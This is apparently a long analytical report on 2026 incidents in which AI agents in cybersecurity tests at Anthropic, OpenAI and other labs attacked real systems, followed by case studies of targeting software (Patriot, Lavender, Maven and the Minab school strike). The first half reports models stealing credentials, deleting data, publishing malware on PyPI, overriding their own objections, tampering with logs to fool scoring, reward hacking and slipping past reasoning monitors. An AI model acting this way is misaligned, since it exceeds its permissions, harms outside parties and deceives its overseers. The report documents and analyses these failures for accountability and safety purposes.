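OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents and described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth followed on 9 September. In all four, an outside partner had built the test, and the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The internet connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

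In a test, Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on PyPI, the public library from which most people install software written in Python, so that a fictional company would install it. It needed an email address to open an account, and it looked for money to pay for a phone number before it found a free email service that worked. The program was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that checks new software for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that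 system to enter the company's database.

Early on, the model wrote that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dropped this objection, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them.

An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the hacked computer as unrelated to the exercise. In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic missed this case at first, then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

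Of the three organisations in the July disclosure, Anthropic had managed to reach two, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In July Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models behave as intended). It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it had changed its mind and admitted that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on.

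Two experiments support this view. In the first, researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the second, they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the model could read the evidence correctly when it was not in the middle of trying to win.

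The research model stopped its attack, but this is less reassuring than it looked in July, because the model usually continued when Anthropic re-ran the incident from earlier points.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

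### Human mistakes and model behaviour

Human error mattered most in Anthropic's four cases. The company believes none of them would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as planned. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had listed the permitted targets, but none of the instructions did.

At OpenAI, the isolation failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software that was supposed to enforce it, not because someone had left access open by mistake. People there also made mistakes: they set impossible tasks, let supposedly separate agents share a service and continued after the warnings in May and June. In the British test, the connection was intentional, so a configuration error cannot explain what the model did with it.

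A mistaken belief in a simulation explains less about these attacks than the first reports suggested. It explains at most part of what Mythos 5 did. Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The agents at OpenAI also recognised that Hugging Face was real. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then reminded itself of its goal. Another hesitated, and a third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

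In each of the well-documented cases, the models kept pursuing a task, or a good score, with little regard for anyone outside the task. OpenAI found that its training had encouraged this. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model. Agents were more likely to join the message board when a task was harder and when they had worked on it longer. As many as 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 198 that no model had ever solved.

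Anthropic searched its models' training for a cause of the biased reasoning but found no single cause. The behaviour did not increase during training, and newer models show less of it.

### Laboratory accidents or early loss of control

Some security specialists see little new in these incidents. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face case "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and thinks the same lessons apply to Anthropic's incidents (McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*). The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the speed and autonomy were new but the techniques were not. On this view, the remedy is to isolate AI agents better during tests.

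There is good evidence for this reading. The models had been told to hack and were running without their normal safeguards. OpenAI later found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with each other or hid what they did. OpenAI's agents did tamper with records of their own actions, but they did so to fool the scoring program, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

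The best evidence that AI systems were not simply pursuing their tasks too keenly also comes from OpenAI's agents. After the company unknowingly wiped their message board, the agents built another within days. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others deliberately ended their own tests, risking failure, so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and spoke of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

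Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen did well, but another type, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A monitor that reads a model's own explanations can therefore repeat the model's mistakes.

These incidents began as accidents, but at OpenAI there was plainly also a loss of control. From 8 to 19 July, agents did things that the company had tried to prevent, and the people in charge did not know. The company could still stop them once it found out. It began halting the tests on 19 July, blocked ExploitGym the next day and had shut down nearly all versions of the research model by 23 July. The more frightening kind of loss of control, in which people know what an AI system is doing and cannot stop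 it, did not happen. Anthropic's cases are closer to ordinary accidents because single agents went through an open connection, although Mythos 5 would have been a problem in any setting that it could mistake for a game.

Better models may not solve this problem. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these numbers predict behaviour outside a simulation.

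### Outside investigations

Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They could study the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but not the earlier warnings, the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster or the quality of the company's safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

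Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected to calling *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* independent. One wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US board that investigates plane crashes. Others pointed out that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6, a model family involved in the attack, because there was so much to read, and that it sometimes understated what the agents had done. The findings about the agents are detailed and often unflattering to OpenAI, so the critics' stronger objection is about scope: no outsider has publicly examined why OpenAI carried on after the warnings, which matters more than the agents' behavior for deciding who was at fault.

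Anthropic has signed a broader agreement with METR. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

Both companies have tightened isolation and monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. It also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

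### California's suit against OpenAI

In August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency. On 24 August, Alabama issued a subpoena, an order to hand over information (Alabama Attorney General (2026)). California issued one in September.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its safety. It argues that this broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, which means endangering or interfering with the community at large. In the complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test such models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

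The complaint covers more than Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports. Bonta's office says it does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

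California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up any profits from the risky practices, and impose financial penalties, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Pusateri pointed to the published reports and new safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

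Other companies had similar incidents, as Pusateri says, but this does not show that OpenAI took enough care. It may even help the state, since a widely known problem is easier to foresee. Bonta has an interest in a mundane explanation of events. He dismissed talk of "rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that puts growth before safety.

OpenAI's own chronology supports much of the argument that the attack was foreseeable. Its staff saw agents communicating and getting onto the internet in May. On 26 May, agents used other people's credentials on Hugging Face's site. In June, staff decided to let a suspicious test continue. OpenAI can answer that the warnings reached different teams, that it pieced some of them together only afterwards, and that nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack before. Besides public nuisance and unfair competition, possible grounds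 for liability include negligence and computer-crime law, which a later section covers.

### What would have made the same behaviour catastrophic

The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it held information about their test. An agent looking for test answers has little reason to attack a water utility, which holds none. But Mythos 5's program ran on any computer whose owner installed it, so Mythos 5 did not choose its victims. The program ran on 15 systems in an hour. The harm could have been far worse if it had stayed online for weeks, deleted data as Opus 4.7 did, and reached hospitals that depend on their records to treat patients.

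Scanning alone could disrupt a plant, because unexpected network traffic can upset industrial equipment. Anthropic's research model scanned thousands of targets before it found a way into one. An agent that happened to get into a plant's operational technology might stop a pump without knowing what the pump was for. Lasting damage or deaths would be less likely, for the same reason that most human intruders fail to cause them, unless the plant's safety systems were weak or the agent's task gave it a reason to learn how the plant worked.

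The harm was also limited because the OpenAI agents ran on computers that one company controlled and could shut down, and because openly available models did not yet have comparable abilities. OpenAI expects that they soon will. If many people ran such a model on their own machines, no single company could shut them all down, and someone could deliberately direct several hundred cooperating agents to attack a power grid.

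## Wrong identifications by targeting software: Patriot and Lavender

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Mistaken identity is far more dangerous when software helps an army decide what to fire at. This software is a classifier, which means it sorts things into categories such as "missile" and "friendly aircraft".

In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq and Kuwait shot down two allied aircraft after mistaking them for missiles, killing three airmen. Twenty years later, a system called Lavender marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Engineers wrote the Patriot's rules by hand, while Lavender reportedly learned its patterns from data, as many newer targeting tools do, including the American Maven system.

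### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and its computer classifies whatever the radar tracks. An operator must authorise firing in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to confuse. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It dropped that instruction during the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step of the defence.

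### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

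The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. One was that the classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending aircraft could match them.

Another was a failure of "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which a battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft automatically replies. The Tornado's encrypted IFF did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

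The crew had little other information. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's IFF. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command found the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules for opening fire but thought the rules were inadequate.

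The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery and damaged the radar, the AP reported. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. No Americans were hurt.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before firing. This precaution failed on 2 April, when a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

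There are two accounts of what went wrong. In Central Command's version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each station's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Agreement between stations is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

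According to Hawley, radar interference had created the track of a missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead. If this is right, keeping the launchers on standby as a precaution meant that an order to ready them was enough to make one fire.

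A Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the directing officer, who had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight. Both statements may be true, because a recommendation is not a punishment. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined the whole Patriot system and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. But the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Different air-defence systems also shared too little information. Patriot's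 largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft, so the board recommended giving operators more control.

The Air Force had already imposed a stricter rule after the second shootdown, forbidding Patriot crews to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile can hit before crews get permission, but luckily Iraq fired no more of them.

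Hawley doubts that a human supervisor is much of a safeguard, because supervisors become complacent. With a poorly trained crew, Hawley argues, the system is in effect fully automatic. Hawley had warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced something they had not practised.

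### What the officers said about Lavender

In April 2024, *'Lavender'*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and the Israeli news site Local Call, described how Israel had chosen people to bomb in the war that began in October 2023. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the targeting software Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

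The officers said the army approved the system for wide use after checking a sample of its results and finding about 90% correct. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person. At that speed, a single officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

There is better evidence for how such a system works. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk about a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool starts with people the army already suspects and looks for what they have in common. It then searches the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics and scores each one. Officers reportedly choose the score above which a person can become a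 target.

Lavender has no list of confirmed civilians to learn from, and its clues can have innocent explanations. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, describes a very similar "target machine". The book's examples of clues include being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses, which civilians fleeing a war also do.

Israel has used several related systems:

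- The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures to attack.
- "Where's Daddy?" tracks phones and alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.
- Fire Factory, which Sylvia (2025) dates to the 2021 fighting in Gaza, analyses data to speed up the planning of air strikes.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does. The organization warns that phone data cannot establish where a particular person is, since people lose, swap and replace phones. A system can therefore identify someone correctly but get their location wrong. If it identified people correctly 90% of the time and located them correctly 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get both right 81% of the time.

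### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the officers' account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that links existing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. Under IDF rules, an analyst has to examine the evidence independently, an intelligence officer has to approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

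These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The six officers said that human approval was often a formality, not that Lavender launched strikes without it. The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what people did under pressure in the first weeks of the war.

When the investigation appeared, the IDF also said that it did not use AI to identify militants, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US looking at report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets*. This part of the denial is harder to believe, because an officer from the IDF's own intelligence service had described a tool for doing that a year earlier.

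The figures of 37,000 people, 90% accuracy and 20 seconds all depend on the accounts of six anonymous officers. The White House said at the time that it had not verified the report, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. Six accounts are stronger evidence than one, but the officers may have seen only parts of the process.

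### How many people a small error rate affects

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and one in ten was marked by mistake, that is 3,700 people. This is not a count of deaths, because nobody has published how many of those marked were attacked. Even if Israel had killed one in fifty of the 3,700, that would be 74 people.

The error rate also leaves out relatives and neighbours who die when a bomb hits the home of a correctly identified target. And it depends on who counts as a militant. Some of the officers said that Lavender had marked people with only a loose connection to Hamas, or none. If an army counts people with loose connections as correct identifications, it will report a lower error rate even though its list is no better.

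"90% accurate" can also mean very different things. The most useful measure here is precision, the share of people flagged by a classifier who are fighters. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of fighters in the population.

Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 inhabitants, 20,000 of them fighters, and a classifier finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags only 2% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any classifier.

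| | Fighters | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 19,600 | 37,600 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 960,400 | 962,400 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 37,600 flagged people are fighters, a precision of 48%. Yet the classifier is right about 97.8% of the population, so its developers could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate. The precision is low because non-fighters outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 2% of them adds 19,600 people. To reach 90% precision and still find 18,000 fighters, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.2% of non-fighters.

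Lowering the threshold makes this worse. Suppose officers want more targets and lower it so that the classifier finds 95% of the fighters but wrongly flags 4% of the others. The classifier then flags 1,000 more fighters and 19,600 more innocent people, and precision falls to 33%.

If human reviewers caught 80% of the mistakes at the original threshold without rejecting any fighters, precision would rise from 48% to 82%. They are unlikely to catch that many if they spend only 20 seconds on each person, especially if they tend to trust the machine.

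Lavender's precision was not necessarily 48%. If the army checked a random sample of the people Lavender had marked, as the officers' account suggests, then the precision was 90%. But if the army tested how many known militants the system could find, one could infer very little from the 90% about how many civilians were on the list.

Patriot had a base-rate problem. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war, against nine engagements of enemy missiles. Patriot batteries hit two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But Hawley counted only 11 engagements in total, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft.

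### Whether human analysts do better

Supporters of targeting software can fairly reply that people make mistakes too. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American fighter for a missile and shot it down. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge did not order the crew to cease fire for almost five minutes. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

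These cases show that people misidentify targets, but not how often, and there seems to be no published error rate for human targeting analysts. The cases are also imperfect examples of human judgement, because modern air-defence crews rely on computers to track aircraft. The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process", but it has not published measurements that would let outsiders check this. A fair test would compare analysts' results with and without the software on old cases in which the truth is now known.

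Targeting software with a lower error rate than human analysts may still make more errors in total, because it produces many more targets. A team of analysts that proposes 50 targets a year and gets 20% of them wrong makes ten mistakes, while a system that marks 37,000 people and gets 10% wrong makes 3,700. According to Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers have said that their tools produce in days a number of targets that once took far longer.

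### Who answers for a known error rate

A measured error rate could make it easier to hold commanders responsible. A commander who knows that a list is 10% wrong and approves it anyway can't claim that the errors were a surprise. The Patriot crews had no such warning, because their training had taught them that the system was reliable. A later +972 Magazine article argues that the people in the chain of command remain responsible, whatever machine they use.

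The opposite argument is that an accepted error rate spreads the blame so widely that nobody is held responsible. The analyst trusted a system the army had approved, the developers expected the analyst to check its results, and the commander relied on both. Each wrong strike then looks like part of the expected 10% rather than a failure that someone should investigate. Similarly, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) accurately told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" for the loss of the Tornado, and no individual was punished.

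The first argument is more convincing when applied to whoever approves the list or sets the threshold, and the second when applied to the analyst who checks a single name. A known error rate should therefore move responsibility up the chain of command, though a later section covers whether the law on verifying targets achieves this. Responsibility can move up only if there is a record of who accepted the error rate and someone outside the chain can demand to see it. After the Patriot shootdowns, investigators had access to the crews' statements and published their main findings, though they punished nobody. For Lavender, the public does not know who accepted the reported 10% error rate, and the IDF denies that there was a list of targets.

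## The missile strike on the Minab school, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. An old record described the school as part of a military base, and neither the people nor the software that later handled the record corrected it. In the Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, the software had misclassified a radar track.

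The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* gives the fullest public account, which comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot check the officials' account against the evidence.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. American intelligence had identified the site as military years before the strike, but its use later changed. Satellite images show new walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

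The school operated openly. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. But the base next door was still there, and Human Rights Watch (2026) placed the school on the compound's interior border. Anyone who checked only whether the compound was still military would have correctly concluded that it was.

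At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The published accounts mention only modifications to the site, so the analyst may not have realised that the building was a school. Even so, the note could have prompted somebody to check the site again, but for more than six years it was kept where strike planners would not see it.

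Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a target list that the United States has compiled over decades. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on it as a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance. Military lawyers examine the list, and military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have been removed. But an entry that was correct when an analyst wrote it can become wrong later without anyone making a new mistake.

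### From the list to the launch

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. American and Israeli planners had prepared for a very large first day of strikes, and more than 1,000 targets were hit within 24 hours. The officials said the order left less time for final decisions about targets.

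The naval division of the Revolutionary Guards was high on Central Command's list because its job is to defend, and sometimes disrupt, the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. Planners entered the Minab site, still recorded as a Guard facility, into a program called the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. The program returned it as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

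The targeting process, which soldiers often call the kill chain, is how a military finds, checks, approves and strikes a target. In the US military, a target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven now sits between the original intelligence and the later reviews. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

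According to Albergotti's sources, people normally review a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if they notice something odd, ask for a closer check by image-analysis software. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a check of the Minab site. A reviewer who did not compare old and new satellite images would have had little reason to ask.

The Pentagon also had teams of specialists in preventing civilian harm, who map where civilians are, estimate how many may be present and look for less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. The Biden administration had expanded these teams after a misidentification led to an American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the teams, and Central Command's shrank from ten people to one.

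None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the group out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. It is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

As a rough estimate, if a basic review takes half an hour, one person working 12 hours a day would need about six weeks to review 1,000 targets, and ten people would need just over four days. With a week's notice, the team that existed before the cut could have checked the whole first day's list, but the one remaining specialist could have checked only a small part of it.

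### The strike and the death toll

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Amnesty International spoke to a Minab resident who had been in touch with four people with direct knowledge of the attack. The resident said staff began asking parents to collect their children at around 10am, about 15 minutes before the authorities announced the closure of all schools. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45am, an hour into the military operation.

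A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran later investigated the strike. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an article on an activist website, quotes the mission's report at length. The investigators counted seven points of detonation across the school and the neighbouring naval base. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor. Shortly afterwards, the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved.

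The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" of the American missiles. This finding does not show that the Americans knew the building was a school.

There is no final count of the dead:

- The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.
- The UN mission gives at least 156. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* reports the same total from the Minab prosecutor, who counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents among the dead.
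- Iran's mission to the UN still gave 168 in November 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*.
- Iran's foreign minister said in March that more than 175 pupils and teachers had died, as TRT World reported.

The prosecutor's figure is probably the most reliable of the Iranian ones, because it breaks the dead down into groups and Iranian officials had no obvious reason to understate the toll. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils killed, which corrects the common description of the victims as mainly girls, used in the International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ Oral statement at HRC urgent debate on protection of children*.

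Even the lowest casualty figure is about three times the threshold in California's law. The Los Angeles Times calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

### What Maven and Claude do

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using AI in warfare. One of its early uses was computer vision, software that recognises people and vehicles in images and video. The Maven Smart System is a much broader product made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, radar and reports from human sources, and lets staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging items on a screen. It can also suggest targets and help staff decide how to hit them, including the fuel and munitions required.

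Maven also uses large language models. According to Albergotti, one of them is Anthropic's Claude, which quickly scans and summarises relevant documents. Many people suspected Claude after the strike because the press had reported its use in the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and because Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon.

Albergotti was describing Claude's general role in Maven, not its role in this strike. There is no public evidence that Claude summarised a document about the Minab site or recommended attacking it, or that any AI system chose the school unaided. The site had a military classification long before planners entered it into Maven, and people had already decided to attack the Guards' navy.

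It is also unclear how the site came to be recommended for the first day. An algorithm may have ranked it highly, or staff may have used Maven mainly to sort targets by criteria they had chosen themselves. The difference matters for judging the software, but in either case the site had already been wrongly classified.

### Human intelligence failure or reliance on AI

In March 2026, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame. They said analysts overlooked changes in the satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

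In September, the officials from the Pentagon inquiry described a series of preventable failures. They agreed that the intelligence was outdated, but they also blamed rushed planning, cuts to the civilian-harm teams and too much reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target, though it isn't clear why.

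The first explanation accounts well for the false record. Maven was not the source of the 2017 judgment that the school was still a barracks, and it did not put the analyst's note in the wrong system. But outdated records are common in intelligence work, and later reviews exist partly to catch them. The March account only partly explains why every later review failed: the reviewers had outdated information and may not have compared it with older images.

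Over-reliance on Maven helps explain that second failure. If each reviewer thought the software had already checked for stale information, a target that came through without a warning would have seemed safer to strike than it was. This resembles automation bias, as when the British reviewers of language tests accepted a wrong answer from software. But staff at Central Command seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the information was current, even though warning them was not one of the software's tasks.

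The September officials worked on the inquiry, so they are better placed to know what happened than Albergotti's sources, who were partly reasoning from how such strikes usually work. But the officials are also anonymous, and they have not said how many people relied on Maven in this way or whether any of those people handled the Minab file. Their account supports the claim that over-reliance was one cause, but not the claim that the school would have survived without Maven.

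Without Maven, the false record would still have been on the list and the Guards' navy would still have been a priority, so the missiles might well have hit the school anyway. But Maven made it practical to meet the deadline that humans had set. Planners could hardly have prepared so many strikes so quickly by hand. They would have had to attack fewer targets on the first day or start planning earlier, and either could have given someone more time to look at the site.

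The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without verifying it properly. This does not fit easily with either account, and the Pentagon officials did not mention it in what they published. If the mission is right, somebody had recent information about the site, not just an old database entry, which would make the failure to notice a school harder to excuse.

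### Whether software could have caught the error

Software could probably have found signs that something was wrong. A program comparing satellite images from different years could have detected the new walls, the separate entrance and the pitch. A language model could have searched for the address and found the business listing. Software could also have matched the analyst's 2019 note to the database entry, if somebody had connected the two systems.

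None of this needed especially advanced AI. According to Albergotti, reviewers asked for a detailed image comparison only after they had noticed an anomaly. Reviewers who did not suspect that their information was old would therefore not have requested the check that could have revealed it. An automatic comparison for every target would have avoided this problem.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that Palantir could have built it earlier. It is unclear whether it would have stopped this strike, because nobody has published how many bad targets it catches or misses.

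False alarms would also be a problem, because buildings change often and a new wall on a military base usually does not mean that a school has opened. If the software flagged 300 of 1,000 targets and only three of those were civilian, hurried reviewers might start dismissing the warnings, and one of those could be for the school. The check would work better if it showed the old and new images side by side and blocked the target until a named person had explained the change.

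Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that future training would have to find "the right balance between humans and machines". He also warned that people could come to rely too much on the machine's output and skip critical review. The Pentagon officials described much the same problem six months later.

### Civilian deaths before and after Maven

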